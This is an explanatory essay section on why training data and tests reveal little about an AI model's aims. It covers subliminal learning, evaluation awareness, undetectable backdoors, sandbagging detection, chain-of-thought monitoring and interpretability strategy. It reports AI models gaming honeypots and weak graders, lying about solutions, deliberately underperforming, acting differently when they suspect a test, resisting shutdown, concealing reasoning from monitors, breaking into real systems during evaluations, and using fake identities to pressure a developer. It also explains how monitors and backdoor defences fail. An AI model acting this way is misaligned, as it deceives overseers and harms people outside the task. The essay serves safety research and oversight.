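*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence functions to rank training examples, then retrained models on different selections. Training on high-scoring examples led to more misalignment, and training on low-scoring ones led to less. However, it remained unclear what made an example influential. Wrong and assertive answers tended to score higher, but selecting examples by these qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score. The most influential examples also differed between models.

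A reviewer could still have objected to the insecure code or the bad advice. But it is difficult to predict how far the effect will spread, which also depends on how the bad answers are presented in the data and on the model trained on them.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case where a reviewer reading the training data would see nothing wrong with it. They had a *teacher* model with a preference for a particular animal generate sequences of numbers, filtered out explicit references to the animal, and fine-tuned a *student* model on the rest. The student acquired the same preference, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They found this effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not between models that started from different random weights.

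Their theoretical explanation depends on the shared start. In a simplified version, the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave it the preference. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J describes how the outputs respond to the weights. If the student takes a step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJδ. The dot product of this movement with the teacher's change is

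δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

So the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about.

Suppose a single weight w sets both the number a model writes, 2w, and the strength of its preference for bears, 3w. Fine-tuning the teacher to prefer bears raises w from 1 to 1.5, which also changes the number it writes from 2 to 3. A student that starts with w = 1 and learns to write 3 also ends with w = 1.5, so its preference rises from 3 to 4.5. In a network with different starting weights, the preference might be −3w, and learning to write the same number would reduce it.

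#### Is a shared start necessary?

In August 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that it is, because the student needs internal structures that connect the same patterns to the same preferences. Two months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer without it. They compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with controls trained on numbers from the unbiased model. For small Pythia models, the results were:

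| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights are not strictly necessary, but transfer is usually far weaker without them. In one of the exceptions, the probability of naming the animal rose by 61 percentage points even though both the starting weights and the data order differed. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training that also made the student worse at predicting text.

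Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer, in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. But these included probabilities for animal names, which did not appear in the text. Removing the names from the loss greatly reduced transfer, and almost eliminated it from one Pythia model to a larger one. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence that unrelated data can carry a preference between different models.

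#### What do the numbers contain?

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two explanations. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to *divergence tokens*, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different tokens. Leaving these out of training removed most of the transfer. Blank and colleagues found that a prompt giving the teacher a preference acts much like a steering vector added to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector.

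Tang and colleagues' results complicate both accounts. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. Students still acquired 40–92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its responses sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so the signal seems to take different forms in different models. Models that were easier to steer also showed more transfer, but this relationship disappeared once Tang and colleagues accounted for the strength of the teacher's preference.

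Someone with ordinary output from the base model could compare the two datasets and detect unusual number frequencies. They still wouldn't know that the difference reflected a preference for bears, or how it would affect a particular student. Numbers from a teacher at one stage of Pythia's training had more effect on later versions of the model than on the version that produced them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can also acquire traits related to the teacher's, such as a preference for a similar colour.

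Filtering a dataset for suspicious words therefore can't rule out subliminal learning. A developer would also need to know which model generated the data, what traits that model had and how closely it was related to the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to check the student after training, by comparing the change in its weights with directions that correspond to words in the base model. This can identify the acquired trait without access to the training data.

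## Why does opacity matter for alignment?

Developers who can't tell from the training data what a model will learn can still test the finished model. Opacity matters for *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, because such tests may not reveal what a model's aims are. The argument has four steps:

1. Tests sample a model's behaviour on a tiny share of the situations it will meet.
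2. Different internal aims can lead to the same behaviour on every test.
3. A model that recognises a test may act differently in it.
4. Test results alone therefore can't settle what the model will do elsewhere.

An "aim" here doesn't require consciousness. It is whatever in the network makes it steer towards some outcomes rather than others across many situations.

### What passing a test shows

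If a model fails at rate p, its chance of passing all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p is more than about 3/n, so a million tests without a failure are good evidence that the model fails less than three times in a million. At a billion requests a day, a rate just below that limit would still mean almost 3,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. An agent may work for hours in surroundings that its own earlier actions have changed, and nobody can put together a representative sample of those surroundings beforehand.

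Behavioural tests can miss a lot, as the case of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 suggests. In such tests, Anthropic found the model roughly as well aligned as Opus 4.8, slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview and better aligned than all other earlier Claude models. But when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the same model a security exercise with access to the real internet, it went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used invented identities to press a developer to approve harmful software.

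Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it found no single cause in training. The models ran without the security safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products, so ordinary users might never have seen this behaviour. But the audits should have revealed what the models tend to do, even if safeguards would have stopped it.

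Misbehaviour can also be hard to find afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents, but missed the fourth because it had overlooked the set of transcripts containing it. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, which is some evidence that such cases are rare.

Tests can also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers could not have caught this by examining the final version of a model, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It was trying to take on that role itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its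 point about timing doesn't depend on that interest.

### Different aims, same behaviour

Suppose one assistant aims to help its users, and another aims to get high ratings. If the graders rate helpful answers highly in every test, both assistants give the same answers. They differ only where a bad answer would fool the grader. Bayes' rule shows what a test result can tell someone who doesn't know which assistant they have:

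odds after the test = odds before × P(result | helpful aim) / P(result | ratings aim)

If both assistants are certain to pass every test, odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the helpful aim stay at 9 to 1 after a million tests. If the helpful assistant is certain to pass some other test but the assistant that wants ratings would pass it only 20% of the time, a single pass raises the odds to 45 to 1, so this one test gives more evidence than any number of tests that both are certain to pass.

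Language models had interfered with attempts to shut them down in the middle of a task, which looked like self-preservation. In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since the model had been told both to finish the task and to allow the shutdown. They tested this without interpreting any weights. When they made clear in the instructions that the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied.

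The shutdown example weakens the argument a little, because when existing tests leave a model's aims unclear, a better experiment may still distinguish between them. But researchers have to think of a rival explanation before they can test for it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also describes the shutdown case as easier than the problems it expects to face. A model that deliberately hid its aims would try to behave so that tests could not distinguish between the rival explanations.

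The other way to make progress is to improve the odds *before* the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that hidden, severe misalignment is unlikely, based partly on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes that researchers designed to produce misalignment, and knowledge of how Anthropic trained these particular models. Such evidence can be good, but it depends on new models resembling old ones. The report lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among its limitations. Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning are further reasons not to infer too much from the training process.

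### When a model recognises a test

Step 3 used to be speculative, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) now treats it as one of several trends that weaken oversight. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

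The 96% figure measures how often the model considered whether it was being tested, not how often it concluded that it was or how often this changed its behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls a model *evaluation invariant* if it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Such a model could suspect a test every time, and the results would be just as reliable.

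Anthropic has some evidence that Mythos 5.2's behavior depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. Investigators with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model scored how strongly the model's internal states represented the situation as a test. Readouts of those states linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

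A model may act more carefully when its situation looks like a test, or it may take more risks because nothing seems to be at stake. In Anthropic's four incidents, the prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet, so actions meant for a simulation could do real damage.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a more direct experiment, which compares behaviour with and without a hint. The task was a *honeypot*, meaning that it offered a tempting and obvious way to cheat. The hint was one line added at the start of the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

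| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards. The first finding comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls the results very tentative. It is at least as worrying that Fable 5.2 seemed to overclaim, lie about its solutions and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, even though it cheated in only about 10% of runs across a set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Someone who looked only at the honeypots would have thought Fable 5.2 was much more honest than Opus 5.5.

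The institute's security exercise led to a similar disagreement. XenoSpectrum reports that both Anthropic and UK AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer models behaved better. The two organisations disagree about why. Better training would explain the improvement, but so would the newer models recognising the test more often. These explanations lead to opposite expectations about how the models will behave in real use, and the improved scores are consistent with both.

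### Why METR thought the risk was low

Developers release models despite all this, so they must have some other reason to think them safe enough. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low". Much of Anthropic's case depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. The absence of evidence for a hidden aim shows little unless this claim is true.

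Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

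METR had reasoned similarly in its 2025 review of the risk from Claude Opus 4, a much weaker model. It thought the model could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without the tests making it obvious. It considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

Developers can avoid the problem of opacity by showing that a model is unable to carry out a catastrophic plan, whatever its aims are. This argument is sound, and capabilities are easier to measure than aims. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and it fails if models can hide what they are able to do.

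### Backdoors that nobody can detect

When behaviour can't settle the matter, looking inside may not settle it either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two limits on detecting a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key control a classifier's output. In their setup, a client pays an untrusted contractor to train the classifier, and the contractor plants the backdoor. The key holder can then change how an ordinary input is classified by altering it slightly. To anyone without the key, the classifier seems normal.

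| | Any classifier | Networks with random Fourier features |
|---|---|---|
| What the client can examine | The outputs of a clean and a backdoored version, on inputs of the client's choice | All the weights and all the training data |
| What no efficient method can do | Find an input on which the two versions differ | Tell a backdoored network from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing |
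| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | A problem called continuous learning with errors is hard |

"No efficient method" has a precise meaning. For the networks with random Fourier features, every test D that runs in polynomial time satisfies

|Pr[D(clean) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored) = 1]| ≤ ε(n),

where D outputs 1 if it judges the network to be clean, n measures the strength of the cryptography, and ε(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such power. Both assumptions are standard. Digital signatures protect most internet traffic, and continuous learning with errors is hard if certain long-studied problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard.

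The result for arbitrary classifiers supports the argument against relying on tests, because a tester could compare the two versions for years without finding a difference. Interpretability could still help, since someone who reads the weights may notice the extra machinery. The other result rules out that kind of detection, but only for a narrow class of networks, those with random Fourier features. Such a network has one hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and never change, so training sets only the output weights. The contractor hides the backdoor by tampering with the random draw.

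If the assumptions behind the two theorems hold, no efficient inspection method can certify every possible network as free of hidden behaviour. Neither theorem shows that ordinary training would produce a backdoor like this; someone has to plant it, using cryptography. A client who can repeat the training with their own random numbers can remove the backdoor without detecting it.

In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, studied when a defender can succeed. They required the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender only had to recognise the trigger when it arrived. They proved that if a computer can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, it can also efficiently defend that class. Under cryptographic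 assumptions, they also proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits. The prospects for defence therefore depend on how much structure the network has, as do the prospects for finding circuits in it.

### What looking inside has added

The most realistic tests of interpretability are *auditing games*, in which one team gives a model a hidden property and other teams try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. They invented 52 flaws, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and described them in made-up documents added to the training data. The model then put chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong. It also exploited flaws that it had learned about only from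 the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim and not just a list of habits. Further training taught it not to reveal this aim when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it.

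This is good evidence that access beyond ordinary testing helps, but weaker evidence that interpretability does. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training documents, where the flaws were written out in plain language. Only one team was restricted to prompts, so skill or luck might also explain some of the difference. All the teams also knew there was something to find, while an auditor of a real model has to decide when to stop looking without knowing that.

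In the second part of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap also looked for hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models and found that neurons can help auditors find it. Neurons have the practical advantage of already being part of the network, so an auditor doesn't have to train a sparse autoencoder first or wonder whether its dictionary left out the behaviour.

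Hidden behaviour from fine-tuning may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. Their activations differed consistently, even on the first few words of unrelated text. Adding this difference to the model's activations made the model write text that resembled the fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect. An aim that developed gradually over a long and varied training run might leave no such trace.

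UK AISI published a less encouraging result in December 2025, from a game that compared ten methods of detecting *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One team fine-tuned several models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and the other team could not reliably tell which ones. The second team's behavioural methods failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Probes on the activations were more promising but also unreliable. Further training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

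Interpretability can also improve ordinary tests. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write Python code in a particular style only when it thought it was being evaluated. They then found a direction for evaluation awareness in the original model's activations and used it to steer the trained model. With steering, the trained model behaved as it would in real use, even when the prompt clearly indicated a test. Google DeepMind's team sees this as a promising use of interpretability, because making tests more realistic is likely to stop working as models get better at recognizing them. Steering needs only one good direction, not an explanation of the whole network. But nobody knows beforehand how a real model behaves when it is unaware of a test, so checking that the steering has worked is harder.

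Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. In the assessment of the model, Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. Behavioural tests could not easily have shown this. If the analyses are right, the model wasn't simply confused about what it was allowed to do, and clearer instructions may not be enough to stop it. As with any probe, though, the analyses don't establish that the representation influenced the actions.

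### Reading a model's written reasoning

For the past few years, developers have had a partial substitute for reading activations. Many models write out a *chain of thought*, a long stretch of reasoning, before they answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it produces a token. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Part of the computation then passes through text, which people can usually read because models learn from human writing.

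*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) described readable reasoning as an opportunity for safety that might not last. Monitors, usually other language models, can search the reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They miss some cases, but they don't require a theory of features or circuits. Investigators can also compare the reasoning with the answer. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading given its own reasoning, which testers could not have noticed from the outputs alone.

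A model's written reasoning was never a full record, as Claude's account of its own addition showed. It is most informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. Fewer tasks are now that hard, and a model can leave out of its written reasoning anything it can work out silently. UK AISI measured the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model in the tests had got beyond about six minutes.

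OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models whose base version has a lower *perplexity* reason better without writing. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.8 reduces it from about 7.4 to 6.0. The main purpose of the first stage of training is to lower the loss, so developers can't easily avoid this effect while improving their models. Some architectural changes strengthen it.

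Models are also gaining control over what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase this control. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when UK AISI told them to, although they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested models only under explicit instructions, so its results don't show how often models conceal anything unprompted. In a separate test, OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew a monitor was present.

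These measurements are indirect, since a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies. When OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own records or weaken monitoring, their reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully altered its reasoning. Still, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

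*Latent reasoning* models could end the practice of reading a model's reasoning as text, because their intermediate results stay as vectors. A vector can carry far more information than a token, which is why Google DeepMind's team thinks the field will probably move to such designs eventually. Experts disagree about whether it will, according to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews. The institute concluded that newer oversight methods, including those that read activations, are not yet mature enough to make up for the oversight that may be lost.

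### How much understanding does safety require?

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the best-known case for trying to understand networks thoroughly. Amodei thought it unacceptable for people not to know how such powerful systems work, and described a race between interpretability and the models' growing abilities. Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems in a model reliably by 2027, much as a doctor does with a brain scan. Amodei also wanted governments to require openness about safety practices and to restrict exports of advanced chips, partly to give researchers more time.

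A scan of this kind needs wide coverage, though not an explanation for every neuron. If researchers can interpret only part of the activity in a network, a clean result means little unless they have reason to think that a dangerous aim would show up in that part. In Gilpin and colleagues' terms, the scan needs completeness only on the question of whether the model has dangerous aims. Nobody knows how much easier that is than explaining the whole network.

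Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, replied that trying to reverse-engineer networks was a mistake. Meteorologists don't predict storms by following individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain decisions neuron by neuron. A network that takes up terabytes is unlikely to have a faithful explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also pointed to years of disappointing results from feature visualisation, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders. They preferred to work from the top down, finding patterns of activation that correspond to concepts such as honesty and using them to monitor and control models.

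The historical part of this argument has weakened since then because there is evidence that many neurons can be understood. The argument about size is stronger, but it applies to explaining a whole network. An investigator who wants to know why a model tried to disable a monitor may need to understand only a small part of the network. Working from the top down also doesn't avoid the basic difficulty, because a direction for honesty, like any probe, may pick out a slightly different concept. Checking this may require the detailed work that Hendrycks and Hiscott want to avoid.

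Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, took a position between the two in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He expected neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to give high confidence that a very capable model is safe. Interpretability tools make errors and miss things, and it is especially hard to show that something is absent from a network. But an unreliable safeguard can still be useful alongside others if they fail in different cases.

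How much a second safeguard adds depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses 20% of harmful actions, and a probe on the model's activations misses 30%. If their failures are independent, both miss only 6% of harmful actions. If the probe misses every action that the monitor misses, the combination still misses 20%, so the probe adds nothing. A model that tries to hide its aims may well cause both to fail at once. The case for using several safeguards therefore depends on evidence about how their failures are related, which is hard to collect while confirmed examples of serious misbehaviour are rare.

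Google DeepMind's team acted on this outlook in December 2025, when it moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team thinks that interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise, so it looks for projects that don't need high-confidence explanations. For example, researchers would investigate whether a model took one suspicious action because it was scheming or because it was confused, rather than try to prove that the model is aligned. The team calls this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", and it requires only enough evidence for a specific hypothesis about that action.

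This requires much less understanding, and it suits tools that explain one output at a time. Its serious limitation is that an investigation starts from an action someone has noticed, so it can't help with a model that behaves well until the stakes are high. To address this, the team proposes adding probes that take little compute and run all the time, and combining them with *AI control*, a set of precautions meant to prevent disaster even if a model is misaligned. UK AISI's experts disagreed about whether such precautions would be enough.

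The team also acknowledges a gap in its methods. Most interpretability research explains how a network produces a single token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of them before it acts. The model picks each token partly at random, so a small change early on can lead to very different reasoning. The team suggests rerunning the model many times from just before and just after a given sentence. If the model reaches the right answer in 40 of 100 runs from before the sentence and 90 of 100 from after it, the sentence probably mattered. This comparison helps researchers choose which step to study, but it doesn't show what happened inside the network during that step.

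Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later, so that it could help with safety work soon. The decision is in slight tension with Amodei's essay, in which he had used the shortage of time to argue for a more ambitious programme. Both positions can be reasonable, because when time is short, understanding networks thoroughly is more valuable if it succeeds but less likely to succeed in time. The teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind seem to have given more weight to the lower chance of success.

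ARC is looking for formal explanations of a network's behaviour that a computer can use directly, without people having to understand them. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed making estimates by assuming that quantities are unrelated, then correcting the estimates whenever someone points out a connection. Suppose a model would do something catastrophic only if two internal conditions held at once, and each holds on one input in 100,000. If they are independent, both hold on one input in ten billion. A million tests would almost certainly miss the problem, but an estimate based on the network's structure could reveal it. If the explanation showed that the same feature triggers both conditions, the estimate would rise to as much as one in 100,000.

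Such an explanation could also help flag unusual cases. If it explains why a model behaves well on its training data, a computer could check on each new input whether the good behaviour arises for the same reason. This would directly address the problem that different aims can produce the same behaviour, without anyone having to name those aims.

The explanation also has to be accurate enough to support a calculation, which is very demanding. So far, ARC has made progress only on small networks. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton estimated how often small transformers would produce outputs too rare to appear in ordinary sampling. ARC had hoped that analysing the internals would help with this problem. Methods that extrapolated from the activations did better than ordinary sampling, but behavioural methods, which searched for inputs likely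 to cause the rare output, did better still.
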